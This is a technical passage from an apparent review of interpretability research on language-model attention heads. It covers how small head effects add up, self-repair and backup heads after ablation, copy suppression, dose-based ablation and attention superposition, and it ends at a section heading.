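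The 51-million-parameter model is a cleaner example of small effects adding up. It learned to recall a secret code word from earlier in a children's story, and in one training run it was correct 84.3% of the time. Xu identified four heads in the first layer and ablated them separately and together.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83.1% | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 80.7% | 3.6 |
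| 0.14 | 77.2% | 7.1 |
| 0.15 | 59.6% | 24.7 |
| All four | 15.1% | 69.2 |

The drops from ablating each of the four heads separately add up to 36.6 points, about half of the drop from ablating them together. Ablating four other heads from the same layer changed almost nothing, so the loss is specific to this group. A researcher who kept only heads with an effect above 5 points would have left out two of the group's four heads.

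Xu describes the heads as redundant, but accuracy can follow the same pattern when the heads' contributions add. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 logit and each of four heads contributes 0.4 to that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 0.6, removing two leaves 0.2, and removing three puts the right answer 0.2 behind. Accuracy on that prompt doesn't change until the third removal, even though all four heads contribute equally. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring the logits as well.

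### Factual recall as a sum of partial answers

Language models also seem to combine weak contributions of different kinds. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", which the model should complete with "Italy". They argue that the model mostly solves these prompts additively, and they give three conditions for this. Several components must each directly raise the score of the right answer, they must differ in which other answers they raise, and their sum must rank the right answer first, even if some of them alone would not.

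They tested this by splitting up each head's direct effect. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its effect on the score of an answer $a$ is also a sum, in which token $j$ contributes

$$\frac{A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V x_j)\cdot u_a}{\sigma}$$

where $i$ is the final position and $u_a$ is the direction in the residual stream that the model reads off as the score for $a$. (This leaves out the scaling step that the model applies to $x_j$ before the head reads it.) Chughtai and colleagues then compared the contributions from the subject, "The Colosseum", with those from the relation, "is in the country of".

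In subject heads, the subject tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation tokens. These heads raise facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome", even when those facts are irrelevant. One subject head raises "basketball" for the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". In relation heads, the ratio is reversed. They raise the names of many countries, mostly regardless of which subject the prompt mentions. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the final token also raise many answers of the right type.

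Some invented numbers show how this singles out the answer.

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither group alone separates its two candidates, but together they put Italy clearly ahead. The model's real rankings show signs of this. After "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", Italy ranks first, Albania second and Rome third.

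The table also shows why the size of an effect depends on which wrong answer is used in the logit difference. The relation heads contribute 0 to Italy minus Spain but 2 to Italy minus Rome. A researcher who used only other countries as wrong answers would leave these heads out of the circuit, although without them the model might well answer "Rome". Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the IOI circuit, because its logit difference leaves out how the model determines that the next word should be a name.

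Contributions can add perfectly in a model's scores even when each looks indispensable to its accuracy. For example, a model might have to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the score for "no" is always 1.5. Only multiples of 6 bring the "yes" score to 2, which is enough to exceed 1.5. If either part is missing, the "yes" score never exceeds 1, so the model always answers "no".

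Chughtai and colleagues explicitly speculate that models may tend to use such sums because several shallow computations are easier to build than one long chain. They also suggest that boosting some wrong answers does little harm as long as the right one ends up well ahead.

The evidence comes mainly from Pythia-2.8b and 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, with smaller checks on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b. Chughtai and colleagues say they did not measure how important each mechanism is, and that the boundaries between the types of head are somewhat arbitrary. The heads they examined most closely are "weak" in the sense that most of them can't determine the answer alone, but they have some of the largest direct effects in the model. The results therefore support the idea that models add up partial answers, but they don't show how much the many heads with tiny effects contribute.

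In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested factual recall in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". For each prompt, they looked for a small set of layers that is enough to process the name, here "Angela Merkel". In the other layers, they replaced the model's activations at the name with those for another person, such as Bill Gates, and checked that the model still answered "German".

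In both models, the name had to pass through several layers. The sets averaged 5.9 layers in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial embedding as one. In about 80% of cases, a second search found a different set that also worked, usually longer and deeper in the model. Hochman and colleagues conclude that a model stores a fact across several layers and can retrieve it in more than one way, but they don't know whether it uses the second route when nobody intervenes.

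This agrees with the older work that no single place in the model supplies the answer, but it does not test additivity. Hochman and colleagues skipped or kept whole layers, each with all its heads and its MLP, and studied how the model processes the name, whereas Chughtai and colleagues studied what heads write at the final token. The layers in a set also work in sequence, each transforming the previous one's output, so removing one disrupts the layers after it, while removing one contribution from a sum leaves the others unchanged.

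### Signal or interference?

Small contributions might also be a by-product of how the model stores information. A model represents many more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so it can't keep them all separate. Strengthening one useful connection then creates or strengthens others that serve no purpose. If most small effects came from this interference, leaving them out would remove noise from the explanation.

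In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic measured how much many small contributions add up to in a model with one layer, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as 331 million direct connections, called virtual weights, between interpretable units (input tokens and positions, MLP features and output tokens). An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

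For example, the largest direct connection from the input "IN" to any output token is to "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Every time this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

To assess the connections, Turner and colleagues used two scores. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction error when one connection is removed, so it is negative for a harmful connection. Effectiveness is the size of the change in the predictions, for better or worse. For a connection of strength $w$ that leads to output token $j$, it is

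$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is how active the source is and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. If other parts of the model have already made $j$ very unlikely, then $p_j$ is close to zero and even a strong connection has little effect. This is why "IN" to "utions" scores about a thousand times lower than the most effective connections from "IN".

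Removing the least effective 70% of this model's connections all at once increased the prediction error by 0.01 nats (the unit of error when using natural logarithms). All the connections together improve on random guessing by 4.94 nats, so more than 230 million small effects add up to about 0.2% of that improvement. Removing 85% still increased the error by less than 0.1 nats.

In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% were helpful on average, about 13% had no effect, and the rest were harmful, though many of these averages were too close to zero to be sure of the sign. The helpful effects in the sample add up to about 13 times the harmful ones, because the largest effects are nearly all helpful. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of the connections would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness. Connections with moderate effectiveness include both helpful and harmful ones,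 and effectiveness alone can't separate them.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to attention heads. Given the model's dimensions, each of its four heads accounts for about 68 million of the connections, some helpful and some harmful. A head with a small total effect could consist almost entirely of ineffective connections, or contain many effective ones that offset each other. The model also has only one layer, so no head takes another head's output as input, and a score can't depend on whether an earlier head is missing.

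For comparison, the IOI circuit leaves out 118 heads, or 82% of the heads in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, or 13%. Leaving out most of the heads had a far larger effect than leaving out most of the connections, although some of those heads are moderately important individually and the two studies use different measures.

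Two practices do carry over: recording whether an effect helps or harms, and measuring it on a wide range of text. Turner and colleagues call a connection harmful only if it makes predictions worse on average over the training text. By that standard, a drop in performance on one task is not enough to show interference. Docstring heads 0.0 and 2.2 lower the score on docstrings with extra arguments, but they may well improve the model's predictions on other Python code or on English text.

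## Can a head matter only when other heads fail?

Wang and colleagues ablated all three of the IOI circuit's name movers at once to check whether they had overlooked other heads with the same function. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these three heads have the largest positive direct effects in the model.

Wang and colleagues then ablated the name movers and repeated their search for heads with a direct effect on the logits. They found new heads and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

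A circuit can match the intact model closely without any of these eight heads. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit with the name movers and the main heads that feed them, but no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. But the baseline no longer matched the model closely when they removed the same heads from both. Without the name movers, the baseline circuit has no head that copies names, while the full model still gets nearly its usual score.

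### What the backups do in the intact model

Wang and colleagues found that the eight backup heads were already doing several different things before the ablation. Four closely resembled name movers. Two attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both, so their effects on the logit difference cancelled out. One mostly attended to the first "John" and copied it, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses and copied the second "John".

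Two of the eight backups, heads 9.0 and 9.7, write exactly the same vectors whether or not the name movers are ablated. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and heads within a layer don't receive each other's outputs. The third name mover, 10.0, is in a later layer. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effect after the ablation, without requiring that effect to have grown, so their list can include heads that were making a small, steady contribution all along.

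*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that the other backup heads, which look idle on IOI prompts, also sometimes move names on more general text with nothing ablated. When the backup heads were given the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they began moving names too. The paper suggests that both kinds of head respond to a shared signal that there is a name to copy, and that the name movers usually respond first and remove the signal. On this account, whether a backup head matters only when other heads fail depends on the prompt.

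Wang and colleagues had expected something like this. They thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that redundancy was more likely to appear when researchers study only a narrow range of the model's behavior.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they ablated one whole layer at a time and compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its total effect.

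McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. To see why, they ablated one layer and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer.

In one example from "The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations", ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many of the later MLPs normally push down the score of the top answer, and after the ablation they pushed it down less.

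At the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of what the ablation had removed. The compensation there was also quite predictable from the size of the ablated layer's direct effect, which explained 92% of the variation at layer 23 of 32. But almost all the compensation at that layer came from MLPs that suppressed the answer less, so the strongest relationship in the data does not show heads replacing other heads. The experiment also can't identify individual backup heads, since it removed whole layers.

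Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads may exist because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards models that can work without them. Compensation in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, weakens this explanation. McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the explanation, but it shows only that compensation can arise without dropout, which may still have encouraged it in GPT-2. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would have a similar effect to dropout.

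### Measuring the repair of a single head

Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model from the Pile, a large training dataset. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score of the correct next token when a head is ablated, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in that head's own direct effect.

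Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which usually has a direct effect near zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is about −0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, which means that changes elsewhere in the model offset 0.3 of the lost 0.5.

The self-repair measure applies only to direct effects. Induction head 5.5, for example, acts only through later heads, so it has no direct effect to repair. Other heads might still be able to replace such a head even if its self-repair figure is low.

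Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the score slightly but noticeably.

They don't give a typical percentage, because the amount of repair varied too much between heads and between tokens. On some tokens it was much smaller than the head's direct effect, and on others it was larger, so the model did better without the head. For head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, they found no clear relationship between the head's direct effect on a token and how much worse the model did without it. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues measured for whole layers therefore can't be used to correct the score of a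 single head.

### Repair without another head

Rushing and Nanda also found that part of the repair comes from the normalisation step just before the logits. This step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. If an ablation makes the stream shorter, the model divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution to the logits grows.

With $S$ for the scale factor before the ablation and $S'$ for the factor after it, and nothing else in the model reacting, the change in the score is

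$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The first term is the amplification of the existing score, and the second is the loss of the head's own contribution, also slightly amplified. A small change in scale can have a large effect because the existing score is usually much larger than one head's share of it. Suppose a token has a score of 15 and a head directly contributes 0.5 of that. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss and the score falls by only 0.21.

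The stream gets shorter because the ablated head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, especially when several components predict the same token. The replacement output usually points elsewhere and doesn't restore the length. For head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the scale factor fell on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

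Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They calculated this figure with the repair on each token capped between 0% and 100%, and they treat it as a rough indication. In the last layer of a Pythia model, no later head or MLP can react, so all the self-repair must come from rescaling. Rescaling makes a head look less important than it is, but it doesn't involve a backup.

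MLP neurons are the second source of compensation after an ablation. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, so together they contribute 0.3. If a researcher ablates the early component, the neuron stops subtracting, and the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, because the ablation removes an erasure.

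Researchers examined how models repair the loss of a head by ablating a late head in several models and measuring how each neuron in the final MLP changed. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible for the repair varied between tokens. When the researchers ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten biggest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. They also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer make small changes that largely cancel out, so the total repair may understate how much the individual neurons change.

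### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also come to suppress an answer less in the same way, as the IOI circuit's two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, do. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what head 10.7 does on text in general.

If earlier components of GPT-2 small predict a token that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love" again because it is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

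McDougall and colleagues checked both steps in the model's weights. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a prediction of a token matches that same token more strongly than any other. For 84.7%, the token the head attends to is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and ran the model on web text. Copy suppression alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

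This mechanism produces self-repair without any head taking over. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses it less and the logit difference partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later head before and after this ablation, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total repair.

Most of the rest came from backups, which attend less to a name when the name movers predict it, so removing the name movers makes them copy "Mary" more. Negative heads attend more to a predicted name, so the same removal makes them suppress "Mary" less. To test whether the backups respond to the prediction itself, McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that raises the score of "Mary" and passed the rest on to the later heads. Most backups behaved almost as before, so they must rely on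 some other information in that output, which McDougall and colleagues did not identify.

Removing a suppressing head can also trigger repair. If head 10.7 is removed, the copied token reaches head 11.10 with a higher score, and 11.10 suppresses it more. So when the other is present, each of these two negative heads can look less harmful to the answer than it is.

### Every ablation as a dose

Relaxing and taking over are different explanations of the same measurement. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, an October 2026 preprint from three researchers at Lexsi Labs, argues that what looks like taking over is mostly relaxing. On this view, the ablation changes only the input to the later components, not the rule they follow.

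To test this, the Lexsi researchers varied the strength of the intervention. They studied four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mainly on the task of judging statements as true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for slightly over half of the verdict.

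Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint of the two. If a researcher replaces the activation with some value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the true and false statements, where it no longer favours either verdict, and −1 sets it to its value on the other statement in the pair. For example, if the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, these doses set it to 3, 2 and 1 on the true statement.

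Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses, though the researcher doesn't choose them. Zero ablation would set this neuron to 0, which is a dose of −2 on the true statement, overshooting the full swap, and +2 on the false one, exaggerating the original signal. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 on individual pairs. If the mean is 2 and another pair has activations of 2.6 and 2.4, the dose on the statement with 2.6 is −5. The Lexsi researchers found mean ablations with doses as large as 5.1.

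They then measured how much various later units contributed at each dose. Each unit is a single MLP neuron or one direction in the output of a head or MLP. To measure its contribution $E$, they replaced its activation with the one from the partner statement, at the matching dose for the core, and recorded how much the model's preference for the right verdict fell. Their proposed law is a straight line:

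$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \text{gain} \times \lambda$$

The own term is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, and the gain is how strongly the unit responds to the core. As the core's signal weakens, a unit with a negative gain (a "counterweight") contributes more, and a unit with a positive gain (a "relay") contributes less.

For example, one neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B has an own term of −1.79 and a gain of −1.16. On the fitted line, it contributes −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 when the core is neutral and −0.63 when the core is fully swapped. An ablation study would count the rise from −2.95 to −1.79 as a repair of 1.16, even though the neuron opposes the right answer in all three cases.

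Of the 81 later units the researchers tested, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at ±½. These predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two figures come from different interventions, and swapping one natural activation for another needn't shorten the residual stream.

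The more relevant test for attention heads is on IOI. The researchers swapped name movers 9.6 and 9.9 between prompts with the names exchanged, and measured the ten heads on their list that are in layers 10 and 11.

| Head | Role given in the preprint | Gain | Fits the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Yes |
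| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, the response is curved |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | No reliable response |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | No reliable response |

Seven of the ten heads fit, and all seven are counterweights. Head 10.7 has by far the largest gain, as expected from copy suppression. Head 11.10 has a curved response because it reads the name movers largely through 10.7, and the response became linear when the researchers also swapped 10.7.

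### Does a straight line rule out a switch?

McGrath and colleagues described two toy models in which an early component supplies $x$, which equals $u$ in the intact model, and a later component adds $f$. In the first, $f = -x$, so the later component always cancels the earlier one. In the second, $f = 0$ when $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise. Ablating the early component leaves the output unchanged in both models, but only the second has a later component that is inactive until the ablation.

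A third possibility is $f = u - x$. This component contributes nothing in the intact model, and its contribution grows by exactly as much as $x$ falls. If $x$ falls to 0 at the neutral dose, the contribution is $u - u\lambda$, a straight line with an own term of $u$ and a gain of $-u$. The toy backup in Gong and colleagues' proof behaves the same way if the name movers are reduced gradually instead of removed all at once.

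A component can therefore follow the dose law perfectly and still matter only when other components fail. The results are evidence against a sudden threshold within the tested range, but they don't rule out heads that contribute nothing in the intact model. The preprint's data include units close to this, though their effects are tiny. For example, one direction in a Llama attention head has an own term of +0.002 and a gain of −0.002, so it contributes almost nothing until the core weakens.

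The evidence that the response follows an exact straight line is also limited. The doses of ±½ lie between the doses the researchers used for fitting, so any smooth curve through the fitted points would have predicted them reasonably well. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, though the curvature was small and adding a quadratic term hardly changed the estimated gains. The researchers accept that their test shows a smooth response but doesn't establish that it is a straight line.

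Their choice of units matters too. They picked units whose outputs strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false", "wrong" and "fake". This made the units easy to interpret, but it probably also made it easier to find ones that directly oppose the verdict. They acknowledge that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is specific to this selection, which would have missed a backup whose outputs were harder to interpret. Of the 68 units, 49 are MLP neurons, and the 18 that belong to attention heads are single channels or directions, each only part of its head's output.

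The law is certified only for doses between −1 and +1. Beyond a full swap, the responses level off, and only 10 of the 68 units stay on their lines. Real ablations often leave this range. Mean ablation of name mover 9.6 did so on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for 9.9. The range also excludes most of the sign changes, since 32 of the 53 units whose contribution changed sign did so only after the core had gone past a full swap.

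The IOI test covers whole heads, but it provides less evidence about backups than the count of seven suggests. Only four of the seven are among the eight backups that Wang and colleagues identified. The other three are negative name mover 10.7, name mover 10.0, and head 11.6. Of the remaining four published backups, 10.1 and 10.6 showed no reliable response, and 9.0 and 9.7 are in layer 9, where the swap can't affect them. The law therefore describes half of the published backups.

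Even these results depend partly on the analysis. In the IOI test, the researchers took the replacement values for each head from the intact model. When they took them from the dosed model instead, as in their main experiment, all ten heads had reliable gains. When they left the intact model out of the fit, two of the heads no longer had reliable gains. Head 8.10 then appeared to have one, although it comes before the name movers, so they can't affect it.

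A component could have almost no response to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. The preprint calls this genuine gating and says that "nothing here rules it out". The seven IOI heads are good evidence that much apparent self-repair is a graded response that was available all along, but they don't establish this for backups in general.

### Deciding whether to drop a head

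A small head's direct effect can grow after an ablation only because the normalisation scale has changed. The head is then writing the same vector as before, so this kind of self-repair is no reason to keep it. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the scale fixed during the ablation, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the scale most.

A head that compensates for failed heads by suppressing the answer less is already active in the intact model. Head 10.7 lowers the score of "Mary" on every ordinary IOI prompt where the name movers predict it, so an account of how the model reaches its usual logit difference should include this head. Researchers who keep only helpful heads will leave it out and may then mistake its reduced suppression for the work of an unknown backup head.

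An idle backup is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues' baseline circuit leaves out all the backups and still matches the intact model. This is evidence that the backups aren't needed while the name movers are working, but not that the model needs the name movers, since it loses only 5% of its score without them. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect but perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important and compensated for, and one can't tell which from an ablation score.

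They are fairly optimistic about circuit analysis. A few components matter far more than the rest, and repair is usually incomplete, so the most important ones should still stand out even when repair hides part of their effect. But they warn that uneven repair can put borderline components on the wrong side of a cut-off. This warning applies most to small heads. Suppose one head directly adds 0.15 to the score, and later components make up 0.1 of the loss when it is ablated. The score then falls by only 0.05, so a researcher with a cut-off of 0.1 would discard that head while keeping one that adds 0.12 and gets no repair.

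If the dose account is right, researchers can look for such heads by weakening the name movers within their natural range, rather than removing them, and seeing which small heads respond. This avoids pushing the model into states that no real text produces, where its behaviour may be misleading. Query weights, which help determine where a head attends, may also suggest which heads to test first. Across the ten IOI heads, the gain was larger in heads whose query weights were better aligned with what the name movers write (a rank correlation of 0.82). With so few heads in the sample, poor alignment is not enough reason to exclude a head.

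A clear response is a reason to keep considering the head. No response is weaker evidence for dropping it, because a head with a threshold might respond only after the name movers are completely removed, and a head such as 10.1 might back up some other group. Dropping a head because it didn't respond still requires ablating the groups it might back up, as Gong and colleagues did with the name movers.

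## Can one computation be spread over several heads?

Training does not require a computation to stay within one attention head, and a head may perform more than one function. Circuit analysis nevertheless usually treats each head as a single component with a single function.

### One head with several jobs

Head 1.4 has two roles in the docstring circuit. It attends to the tokens just before the current one in one part of the prompt and acts as an induction head in another. In 2023, researchers in the MATS training programme ran the model on 5,000 prompts from its training data to see what else the head does. They collected about 5 million attention patterns, one for each position from which the head attends.

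The researchers sorted a pattern into a category only if simple behaviours accounted for at least 95% of it. The most common category was attention to the last few tokens, followed by inactive patterns, in which the head attends to a marker for the start or end of the text. Many patterns fitted no category, including about 87% of those at two kinds of indented line break. The researchers think that in most of these the head attends to a line break with deeper indentation.

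They then wrote prompts for three behaviours. In each prompt, they replaced the head's attention pattern at one token with a pattern that attends only to the start of the text.

| Behaviour | Right answers, intact | Right answers, pattern replaced | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 100% | 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
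| Attending to the last few tokens | 100% | 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Replacing the pattern at other tokens made little difference, so a score averaged over all positions would greatly understate the head's importance at the positions where the model uses it. The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out each behaviour, so the figures measure how much the head can matter but not how often it does. Still, a label such as "induction head" may describe only one of a head's functions.

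### A fragment in each of several heads

In attention superposition, a model fits in more attention functions than it has heads by spreading each function across several heads, so each head holds parts of several functions. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan looked for this in toy models described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*.

They trained small one-layer transformers on skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, the next token is C". Two such rules are "keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay". A head could attend to "keep" from either "in" or "at", but the vector it copies, $W_O W_V x_j$, depends only on the token it attends to, so it would raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay" in either case. When the training data contained more such clashing rules than the model had heads, the model encoded each rule across at least two heads.

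Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked out how two heads can handle many of these rules without error. Head A always attends to the current token and predicts as if "keep" had appeared. Head B attends to "keep" if it is there and writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, head B attends to the current token and writes the negative of head A's output. With invented numbers for the change in the right token's score:

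| Text | Head A | Head B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | +3 for "mind" | 0 | +3 |
| put … in | +3 for "mind" | −3 for "mind" | 0 |
| keep … at | +3 for "bay" | 0 | +3 |
| put … at | +3 for "bay" | −3 for "bay" | 0 |

On texts that contain "keep", head B has no direct effect, and zero ablation of it changes nothing. A researcher who tested only these texts would leave it out, although without head B the model would predict "mind" after every "in". Resample ablation makes head A look irrelevant instead. Replacing head B's output on "keep … in" with its output from "put … in" makes it write −3, and the total falls to 0. Replacing head A's output in the same way changes nothing, because head A writes +3 on both texts.

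Trained models divide the rules less neatly between the heads, with each head handling a subset. Conerly and colleagues also say they are no longer certain that this counts as superposition, at least in the strict sense of features stored as directions. Whatever the arrangement is called, neither head can implement the rules alone.

A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), is closer to the strict sense. The researchers made up five attention functions, each with its own attention pattern and copying matrix, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with two heads. The model learns a pair of numbers $m_f$ for each function $f$, giving its strength in each head, and uses them to mix both the patterns and the copying matrices. Multiplying this out, the output at position $i$, before a final step that sets negative values to zero, is

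$$\sum_{f,g} (m_f \cdot m_g) \sum_j A^f_{ij}\, W^g x_j$$

where $A^f$ is the pattern of function $f$ and $W^g$ is the copying matrix of function $g$. The terms with $f = g$ are the wanted ones, and the rest are interference.

Suppose two heads carry three functions with strengths (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each wanted term then has weight 1 and each interference term has weight −0.5. The second function gets a quarter of its wanted term from the first head and three quarters from the second. Ablating the first head destroys the first function but leaves the second at three quarters of its strength, so someone who studies only the second function might think the loss is minor.

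In the trained model, the five functions formed a regular geometric arrangement when the copying matrices were sparse. Sparse matrices have few nonzero entries, which makes interference rarer. The researchers mostly saw no superposition when the matrices were dense. They gave the model its attention patterns, so the experiment doesn't show how a transformer would form them.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacements for single layers of an 18-layer transformer language model. Each replacement had 100,000 features, and each feature had its own fixed mix of the original heads' attention patterns, which determined where its information went. A second version that limited each feature to one head usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and its features more often linked tokens with no apparent relation.

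The mixed version can do everything the single-head version can, so it had to fit at least as well. The size of the gap and the less meaningful features are better evidence, and Jermyn and colleagues count them as moderate support for superposition. Induction did not look spread out, since its features relied mainly on known induction heads.

Functions may also span more than one layer. A single sparse code for the values carried by the heads in both layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate codes with the same error. Jermyn and colleagues treat this as significant evidence, although heads in both layers might be reading the same information from the residual stream.

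### Taking the weights apart

If a function can extend over several heads, researchers need a way to find it without assuming where its boundaries are. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper mainly from the interpretability company Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split up the model's weights with a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

The method starts from the fact that a layer can store the query matrices of all its heads as one large matrix, and the same goes for the keys, values and outputs. VPD approximates each large matrix $W$ as a sum of rank-one pieces:

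$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece outputs $U_c$ scaled by how strongly its input points along $V_c$. In the query matrix of a layer with six heads, $U_c$ has six segments, one per head, so a single piece can act in one head or in all of them. The pieces and a remainder $\Delta$ sum to the original matrix.

A separate neural network then learns to assign each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token position. An importance of 1 means the piece must stay, and 0 means removing all or part of it doesn't change the output. Training pushes these values down so the model needs as few pieces as possible at each position.

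To check the importances, VPD multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and runs the model with the altered matrix

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta$$

where $m_\Delta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The output has to stay close to the original. Some of the multipliers are random. For others, an optimiser searches for the combination that damages the output most, which is the adversarial part. A further penalty falls on pieces that are important on many inputs, to encourage VPD to break them into more specialised ones.

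The usual test of a circuit removes everything outside it at once. Suppose two pieces add +2 and −2 to a score. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher using this test could discard both. VPD's optimiser can remove just one, which shifts the score by 2, so VPD has to mark both as important.

This resembles the definition of a negligible head, which requires the head's effect to be small whatever else is missing. But VPD never fully removes a piece it has marked as important. If either of two pieces is enough to produce the right answer, VPD can give one an importance of 1 and the other 0, and no permitted combination will reveal the mistake. The method is therefore better suited to finding parts that cancel than backups.

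### Previous-token attention across a layer

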